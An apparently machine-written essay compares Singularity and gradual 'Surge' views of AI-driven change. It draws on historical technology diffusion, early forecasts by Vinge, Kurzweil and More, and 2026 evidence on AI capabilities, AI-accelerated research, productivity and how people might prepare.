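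Some arguments for a sudden break leave out the time that research spends waiting for the physical world. One of them, on the LessWrong page *BCIs and the Ecosystem of Modular Minds*, is that AIs thinking 20 to 100 times faster than people could do at least 20 to 100 years of research in one year. If waiting takes up a fifth of research time, they would do only four or five years' worth. In the next stage of the argument, the AIs raise their own speed to 1,000 times the human rate and design even faster hardware, which they might manufacture at once by using living organisms. That last step is important because it would remove the physical bottleneck, but nobody yet knows how to grow a computer in this way.

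Amdahl's law also counts against More in one respect, because it limits how quickly a single project can finish but not how many projects can run at once. If a million AIs work on a thousand projects at once, and each project needs two years of building and testing, very little changes for two years and then a thousand results arrive together. People living through this might find the change more sudden than if there had been no delay. For the effects to be as smooth as More expected, the delays have to differ between projects, or some resource such as laboratories has to limit how many projects can run in parallel.

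Max More thought that areas of slow progress, such as programming tools, hold back areas of fast progress. Kurzweil disagreed, replying that people who still plough with oxen have not slowed Intel's design of microprocessors. That is true because Intel does not depend on those farmers, but it does depend on programmers. Kurzweil himself estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only every six years, while the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every year.

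If a task is half programming and half computing, then after twelve years at Kurzweil's rates the computing half is 4,096 times faster and the programming half four times faster, so the whole task is eight times faster. From then on, programming takes nearly all the remaining time, so the speed of the whole doubles every six years. The slow part limits the whole, as More said it would, but progress is still exponential, which is close to what he meant by a Surge.

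### Electric motors and business computers

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century and by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

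In 1990 the economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the layout of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would tear down a sound building for these gains.

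Computers followed a similar course. General Electric bought one for its payroll in 1954, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by about 3 percent a year until 2004, after which growth fell back to roughly the old rate. By 1998 More had noticed the improvement and thought it came from companies finally reorganising around the technology.

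In both cases about forty years passed between the first commercial use and a clear effect on productivity. This is the best historical evidence for More's view, but some of the delay had other causes. Early motors and computers were expensive and could do little. In the early 1990s computers made up only about 2 percent of business equipment and buildings by value, so excellent returns on them would hardly have shown in the totals. Part of the gain after 1995 came from the computer industry making much better machines at lower cost, not from companies learning to use them.

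A superintelligence would be powerful from the first day, so it would avoid the delay that comes from weak early versions. It might also avoid much of the learning, because it could work out the best factory layout without decades of trial and error. It would still have to wait for new buildings. The total delay would probably be much shorter than forty years, though nobody knows how much shorter.

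The two cases also don't look like Surges. Extra growth of 1.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 left output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain in 1920s factories was larger, more than 60 percent in ten years, but it didn't make anyone posthuman. Both cases are evidence that the brakes exist, but we can't learn much from them about whether change would still be fast with the brakes on.

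### Do people adopt new technology faster now?

Kurzweil answered that adoption was accelerating along with everything else. He measures adoption by the time from an invention to its use by a quarter of the American population. He usually gives 46 years for electricity, 35 for the telephone, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer and 7 for the World Wide Web.

The trend is probably real, but the starting dates exaggerate it. Kurzweil counts the web from 1991, although it ran on an internet that dated from 1969 and on computers and telephone lines that people already had. If we count from 1969, the 7 years become 29. The measure also records when people get a device, which is easier than using it well. Someone can buy a mobile phone in an afternoon, but a hospital may have to change the jobs of hundreds of people to use new software well.

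Max More pointed to fuel cells, which scientists had known about for decades and which in 2002 seemed "poised to make a major contribution to our energy supply". Kurzweil agreed that they were ready for rapid growth. Nearly 25 years later, they still supply only a tiny share of the world's energy, so even More's view of them was too optimistic.

Anders Sandberg had considered the spread of technology in more detail in 1998. He had seen the same shortening of adoption times in a graph from *Forbes*, and he noted that Swedes still called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", a name from the 1980s, when hardly anyone else had one, although owning one was no longer a sign of status. But he also saw limits to growth. Even advanced factories need time for development, testing and changes of equipment, and as knowledge grows, each project needs more kinds of specialist. A small group therefore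 can't easily get far ahead of everyone in every field, because it would have to grow to include the experts it lacks. Sandberg put the smallest group that could keep developing by itself somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy.

This supports a Surge as long as the experts are people. If AIs could copy a trained specialist in minutes, as Yudkowsky expects, Sandberg's minimum group of experts would be much easier to assemble.

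Hal Finney suggested on the Extropians' list that ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had long been many more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been a limit on growth. If Hanson was right, a large number of new ideas from AI would add to the backlog of unused ideas more than it would speed up the economy. Better ideas might still help if they included ways to reduce that backlog.

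### Sunk costs, rivals and regulators

Vinge thought new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would soon have to adopt them, even after investing enormous sums in older ones. The owners of the old infrastructure might see this as a disaster.

A firm gains by scrapping a working machine when the full cost of production with a new machine, including its purchase, is lower than the running cost of the old one. Suppose that, for each unit of output, the old machine costs $60 to run, and the new one costs $50 to run plus $20 to cover its purchase. The new machine's total is $70, so the firm keeps the old one. If the new machine costs $15 to run, the total is $35, and the firm should replace the old one at once. Sunk costs therefore slow small improvements much more than large ones. Superintelligence would presumably bring many large improvements, so Vinge has the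 stronger argument here, although someone would still have to make all the new machines.

There is a similar answer to the objection that organisations are slow to change. Kurzweil agreed that many can't master change, but replied that those won't be the ones to thrive. But competition takes time too. Amazon started in 1994, and the retailer Sears, which had good reason to learn from it, didn't file for bankruptcy until 2018.

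Regulation and protest can stop a technology's growth as well as delay it. American nuclear power grew from nothing in the 1950s to about a fifth of the country's electricity around 1990, and has stayed near that share since. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Regulation was only part of the reason for the plateau, as high interest rates and slower growth in demand also ended many projects in the 1970s and 1980s. If AI followed the same course, it would grow quickly and then level off, falling short of a Surge.

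However, one country's rules don't bind the others. France decided in 1974 to build reactors as fast as it could, and by 1990 they produced about three-quarters of its electricity. Prisco, who like More expects a Surge and never believed much in a hard takeoff, complained in 2009 that the obsession with safety was a disease of old Western societies, which he compared to the way many old people come to avoid all risks. A friend back from Africa had told him that people there were hungry for change. If he was right, strict rules in one region would push development elsewhere more than they would slow it worldwide. Software is also far easier to move between countries than a reactor.

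Vinge (1993) concluded that progress toward superhuman intelligence was probably unavoidable. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it mainly ensures that someone else gets it first. In 1998 he imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and taking ever larger risks in the final hours. Under such pressure, governments would be more likely to loosen restrictions on development than to tighten them.

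Kurzweil compared political and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. His example was the American controversy over embryonic stem cells, which he thought had sped up research into turning one type of cell directly into another without using embryos. The science advanced as he expected. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones. Treatments based on the discovery have reached patients much more slowly, as More would have expected, because they have to go through years of testing.

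### An economy without people in it

The obstacles that More expects to slow change mostly depend on people, such as customers who distrust a product, managers who protect their departments, and regulators who want more evidence. Machines that did business mainly with one another would face fewer of these obstacles. The CRM problem, for instance, would not arise in a company without salespeople.

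*Keep The Future Human* warns of a "runaway hyper-capitalism" in which companies run largely by AI compete in electronic markets for finance, sales and services, at speeds beyond human understanding or control. Vinge hinted at something similar in 1998, when he wrote that one can argue progress will slow when it no longer pays, but must then ask "who (or what)" is receiving the return. A machine that buys computing power, electricity and other machines is not limited, as human shoppers are, by how much novelty it can take in a year.

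Such an economy would still need mines, power stations and chip factories, and its growth would depend on how long its machines took to build an equal quantity of new ones. If it started at a thousandth of the size of the human economy, it would catch up in about ten years by doubling every year, or in about ten months by doubling every month. A chip factory now takes two to four years to build, so even an economy free of every human institution would need new construction methods to double its chip output every month.

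Two contributors to the 1998 discussion wondered whether most people would notice a Singularity. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, suggested that superintelligent machines might not compete with people for the same resources, and so might have little reason to dominate them. He pointed out that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Benford thought that if a small group did go beyond view, most of humanity would barely be aware of it. The machines could then go through a sudden break while everyone else experienced a Surge, or something slower. Judged by the human condition, this would count as a Surge, although Vinge might fairly object that this test leaves out the most important event in history.

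A bypass is the most serious threat to More's argument because it would remove several brakes at once. More assumed that superintelligences would have to work at the pace of human organisations because those organisations would remain dominant. They seem very likely to remain so for the first few years. After that, their dominance depends on how much of the economy people hand over to machines, which might be a great deal if machines ran companies more cheaply.

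### Is the Surge too elastic to refute?

One objection is that the idea of a Surge may be hard to disprove. A Surge may include pauses and a sudden beginning, and in the version that 33rd Square quotes, it "might trail off". Supporters can therefore attribute slower progress than expected to the brakes, and faster progress to the surge itself.

More denied that human life would be transformed within a few months, even if superintelligence arrived without warning. This is a bold prediction that a single event could refute.

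The Surge idea is much harder to test against slow progress, because More never said how long a pause may last before it counts as stagnation. His dates from 2002 still give a rough deadline. His best guess for the posthuman transition was around the middle of the century, and he thought it would probably come by 2100. If people in 2100 still live much as they do now, that expectation will have failed, and blaming regulators and old equipment for the delay should not count as a defense.

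People who expect a Singularity can also postpone the predicted date. Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's first date of 2021 both passed without one, and neither failure refuted the idea of an intelligence explosion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects a fast takeoff and expects AI's effects to spread over decades, acknowledges this difficulty. It describes its goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and it does not try to predict what comes after the period it describes, much as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity.

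The brakes also need independent evidence, because it is circular to infer them from slow progress and then use them to explain it. Paul David's account of electrification avoids this problem, since historians can find out how old the factories were and which ones had rearranged their machines without first looking at productivity figures. Max More has not done the same for his list. He would have to say in advance which technologies each brake will delay, and by how many years.

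## Which of the two does AI progress up to late 2026 resemble?

People who expect a Singularity and people who expect a Surge disagree about what happens once AI can improve itself without help, and about how long the rest of the world then takes to change. They can still agree about what AI will be able to do next year.

| | What AI can do | Effects on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Ability rises, perhaps unevenly, until AI can do AI research by itself. It then goes far beyond the human level within months or less. | They may be small beforehand. Superhuman intelligence then transforms human life within months. |
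| Surge | Ability rises fast and, on the whole, ever faster, with possible pauses. A sudden leap is also compatible with a Surge. | They build up over decades, in some industries and countries before others. |

AI's abilities up to December 2026 have grown fast enough to fit either a Singularity or a Surge. Its weak effects on the economy look more like the early years of a Surge, but people who expect a Singularity also expect the years before it to look fairly ordinary. Evidence about feedback, meaning how much AI already speeds up its own improvement, is therefore more useful than evidence about abilities or economic effects.

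### Mathematics, task length and paid work

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The first solution is an algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within a set of linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the disproof.

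Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2024 and gold-medal standard a year later. Sixteen months after that, AI was settling questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. That is too slow for a hard takeoff but very fast by other standards. Some famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open in late November, according to a Yam News report that month.

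Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build a factory or wait for an experiment. Progress in mathematics shows how fast AI's ability can rise where the constraints More describes hardly apply.

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress in software work by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. To set each task's length, it pays skilled people to do the task and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The agent's "time horizon" is the length at which this chance is 50 percent. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that an AI usually needs much less time than a person. The people METR hires are also new to each project, so someone who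 knew it well would often be quicker.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November, which use longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats figures from The Information that put the horizon of the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. By the same figures, the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about 10-fold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold a year) and 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold a year).

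Shrinking doubling times are a sign of super-exponential growth, but these periods overlap and METR has changed its tasks. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a specific date.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

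Doubling a task's length also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling adds about the same difficulty. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range, may therefore be an illusion. This doesn't explain the later rise from half an hour to a week.

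The rise surprised some specialists. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (95 percent interval: 5 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. Stanford HAI (2026) describes the same problem across the field, with tests designed to stay hard for years becoming too easy within months.

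AI still does worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this weakness with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well for decisions such as which research direction to take. An AI that improved itself without people would have to make many such decisions.

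Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares test results with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon extrapolated from tests was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as in Google's. If the real-work horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only eighteen months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the tests implied. This is four months of data from one company, but if the gap keeps widening, test results will be a poor guide to when AI can take over research.

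The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the paper scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Opus 5.5.

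Because a percentage can't exceed 100, the odds of success measure this change better. They rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase in just over a year. The gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models suggests that progress comes in fairly large steps, which give less warning of an explosion than many small ones would. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects.

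### AI that helps to build AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study so far of how much AI speeds up its own development. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

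The main measurement is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would hide real differences.

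Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

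In an intelligence explosion, the pace of AI progress would have to keep rising, so a doubled pace is not yet enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects the pace to keep rising, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He concedes that the scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on the scores of unreleased models.

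The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had predicted. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

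Anthropic's figures for code are far more dramatic. In mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that the company disclosed the 90% figure in a securities filing, along with daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

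A 45-fold increase in code has come with roughly twice the progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, offers an explanation. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became free and instant, researchers could then do only twice as many projects, and so would produce only twice as much code. A much larger increase means that people now use more code for each result, presumably because code is easy enough to produce that they test ideas they would once have dropped. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law.

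*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. AI "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from general instructions and a person supervises.

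The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. The sharp rise may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once it crosses a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them all up to it. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, but no task had reached full autonomy. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic admits that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, so the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

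### Growth, jobs and daily life

Output per hour in American business was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years. It was faster than in 1973–1995, when computers seemed to have no effect on productivity, but slower than in the boom of 1995–2004.

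Total output looks stronger. Third-quarter US growth was revised up to an annual rate of 4.3%, which Axios attributes to consumer spending and investment fuelled by the AI build-out (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). But spending on data centres counts as output even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive, and one good quarter doesn't establish a trend. More was right in August 2025 that AI had shown no sign of speeding up economic growth, and the productivity figures still give him little reason to change his mind. The Decoder reports that Anthropic halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after it counted how often Claude failed at real tasks.

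AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases.

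For example, if one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Epoch AI considers another explanation, a temporary burst after coding agents became good enough for general use in late 2025.

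Consumers have been quick to try AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That is between 2 and 3 percent of the population. At that pace, Muse would reach a quarter of the population about fourteen months after its launch, whereas Kurzweil counts seven years for the web. Muse had an advantage over the web, though, because Meta could offer it to people who already had phones and Meta accounts.

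*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists said it saved them almost seven hours a week. At that rate, forty hours of work would take about 33, a speed-up of roughly a fifth. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

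This is close to what Hanson predicted in 1998, when he argued that the world already had more ideas than it could carry out. Self-reported savings are unreliable, and people may not notice when AI leads them into wasted work. Still, if the physical bottleneck were already gone, scientists' untested ideas would probably not be piling up.

### How the old forecasts have fared

In 1998, Vinge named three signs that a Singularity was approaching. The first, the rise of unpredictable "biological" software, has happened with neural networks.

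The second sign was that the most effective research groups would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Clark describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one person directed nine AI research agents, and he expects some of the company's teams to hire fewer people than planned. But very experienced people have become more valuable there, because projects now depend more on what people can imagine doing. This sign has appeared only partly, because the shortage is now of people who can choose and check research rather than carry it out.

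The third sign was persistent technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving to new industries. The nearest evidence is that American employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that 2026 may be the first year the share is below half since records began in 1929. But the share falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, even if nobody loses a job, so this sign is still missing.

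In 2002, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's computing power, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion calculations per second at ordinary 32-bit precision and about 660 trillion at 8-bit precision, which is enough for many neural networks. Per $1,000, that is 50 to 400 times less than he predicted, even excluding the cost of the rest of the computer. His curve reaches the 32-bit level in about 2016 and the 8-bit level in about 2019, so his forecast was four to seven years too early.

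Measured from Kurzweil's figure for 2002, computing power per dollar doubled every 16 to 20 months, while his double exponential required it to double about once a year. Its growth was therefore roughly exponential, as it would be in a Surge.

Kurzweil was also wrong about where the software would come from. In his dialogue with More, he expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he thought people would complete by 2029. Instead, developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without any detailed model of the brain, and the resulting AI can settle famous mathematical problems. A forecast can still be roughly right about when machines become very capable, even if it is wrong about the price of hardware and the source of the software.

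More's range for the posthuman transition, 2020 to 2100, is so wide that it has hardly been tested. Nobody became posthuman before 2020, and his best guess is still about 25 years away. Some of his more specific expectations look less accurate. He thought very long lives would probably come before superintelligence, but nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, while AI has advanced much faster than medicine. He also thought superintelligence was more likely to emerge from networks of people and computers, or from closer links between the two, than from a single AI. Today's leading systems are AIs that companies train in data centres, although people do use them all day.

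### Rival readings of the same evidence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had already begun, but he described a process that More might have called a Surge. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he wrote, along a smooth curve that looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and that year's results in mathematics have supported this prediction. But he also thought that a decade of research might one day be done in a year or even a month, and change that fast would no longer be gentle.

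Clark speaks of "living through the singularity" and thinks AI may be able to develop its own successor within two years. He predicts that robots will start doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028 and that AI will design its successors by itself that December. If he is right about both, robots will have been in ordinary workplaces for only eight months when full self-improvement begins. More's brakes should matter most in that case, because the physical world would start far behind.

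The Decoder summarises three futures that Anthropic has described. In the first, which the company thinks unlikely, the trend stalls because growth turns out to follow an S-curve or because energy and chips run short. In the second, AI keeps making work more efficient while people set the direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path, the closest of the three to a Surge.

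Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results on judgement support their view that this gap is large, and Naam's comparison suggests it is growing.

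The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew nearly the opposite lesson from mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Much of it does, since a programmer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error. But a trial can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and choosing which one to run requires the judgement that models still lack. The analogy is stronger for the everyday work of improving AI than for deciding its direction. Even if Patel is right about every date, he could still be describing the start of a Surge, because he forecasts what AI will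 be able to do, while Kapoor and his colleagues mainly forecast how fast the world will respond.

Ege Erdil, another researcher, gave his forecasts in a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040, which fits a Surge, but a 20 percent chance of an explosion within about two years is very high for someone on the cautious side of the debate.

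### What the data cannot yet separate

It may take more than another year of measurements to tell a permanently faster pace from one that keeps accelerating. Suppose that AI now improves at twice its old speed. The next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the speed stays the same, and about 2.9 years' worth if it doubles again during the year. The interval around METR's current estimate, from 1.5 to 2.8, is wide enough to hide that difference. In the following year, the figures would be 2 and 5.8, and almost any test could tell them apart unless it had become too easy by then.

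The gap between checkable and open-ended work is just as hard to interpret. It could be a delay of a year or two, with judgement improving along the same curve as coding but from a lower start, or a lasting limit on what current training methods can teach. Patel's forecast depends on the first explanation, and a few months of company data are not enough to show which is correct.

The economic figures are even less informative, because nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence would do to an economy. Output per hour that grows by 2.1 percent a year doubles in 33 years. An economy might grow at this rate shortly before a Singularity, in the slow first years of a Surge, or in the future More called Linear Progressive, where AI solves famous problems but most people's lives change about as gradually as their parents' did.

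## How does each expectation change the way people prepare?

In 1998 Bostrom pointed out a practical problem with Unpredictability, the claim that people can know next to nothing about life after the Singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to steer towards a good Singularity, because they could not tell which present actions would make it better or worse.

Bostrom thought that people could predict some things about a future with superintelligence. If several superintelligences competed, economics would help explain their behaviour. People will also create or become the first superintelligences, so they may be able to choose what those superintelligences value. A superintelligence might turn the universe into park benches if someone gave it that goal, so the choice of goal matters enormously even if nobody can picture the result. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom returned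 to the idea that planners should give up prediction because technology forecasts are so unreliable. But he noted that policies on matters such as climate change and nuclear waste already rest on assumptions about humanity's future, which people can at least state openly and criticise.

Sandberg worried that the idea of a Singularity weakened people's will to act. He considered the "transcension" the most dangerous of his three senses of the word, because people who discuss it often conclude that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer appeals to the will of God. He thought it also made many people feel helpless, since they saw the event as all-powerful and inevitable. Nielsen called a similar attitude the "Defeatist Hypothesis" and replied that we can judge some outcomes more likely than others without being certain. For example, nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American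 presidential election, but it was reasonable to give Clinton much better odds than Dole.

Finney (1998), writing on the Extropians' list, examined the popular comparison of humans facing posthumans with insects facing humans. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, which helps it escape people with nets. People might likewise learn enough about posthumans to stay out of trouble without understanding them. The analogy is less reassuring than it seems, because butterflies evolved this habit over millions of years among large animals, while people have no experience with superintelligence.

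### Three futures to plan for

Vinge divided the future "for planning purposes" into no Singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. His division is much coarser than Porter's proposed scenario matrix, but it separates futures by how much a person's preparations could achieve. Without a Singularity, ordinary prudence is enough. A soft takeoff gives people years to learn and adapt, and Vinge called it "a matter of life and death" to think about superhumans in advance in that case. A hard takeoff might leave people only hours to adapt.

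When people plan, they should give little weight to futures in which their plans would make no difference. Suppose someone puts the chance of a hard takeoff at 60 percent, a soft one at 25 percent and no Singularity at 15 percent. If nothing they do will affect how they fare in a hard takeoff, their choice between plans depends entirely on the other 40 percent. Vinge thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but most people who agreed with him still had reason to prepare for a slower future.

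The exception is anyone who can influence how the first superintelligence is built. They have to do so before a hard takeoff begins, so a hard takeoff may be the most important case for them to prepare for. Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI follows this reasoning.

Max More expected a Surge but allowed that he might be wrong. He ended his 1998 comment by joking that, just in case, he would tighten his seatbelt, keep taking smart drugs and treat all computers with the greatest respect.

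### Saving or spending

In his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, More said that rational planning depends on whether the human era has 25 years left or at least 50. Someone might save heavily to earn compound returns, or spend almost everything until progress accelerated sharply.

Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation. A dollar then grows to $4.32 in 30 years, but it helps its owner only if money still matters by then. Saving the dollar has a higher expected value than spending it now if the chance that money will still matter is above about 23 percent (1 ÷ 4.32). Someone who is 70 percent sure that a Singularity will make money pointless within 30 years puts that chance at 30 percent, and so should still save.

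The threshold falls from 61 percent for a wait of ten years to 14 percent for a wait of forty, because money has longer to grow. But a longer wait also gives a Singularity more time to arrive. If the chance that money becomes pointless is the same every year, the two effects balance when that chance is 4.8 percent a year, or an even chance within about 14 years. This calculation favors spending for people who expect money to become pointless sooner than that, and saving for everyone else.

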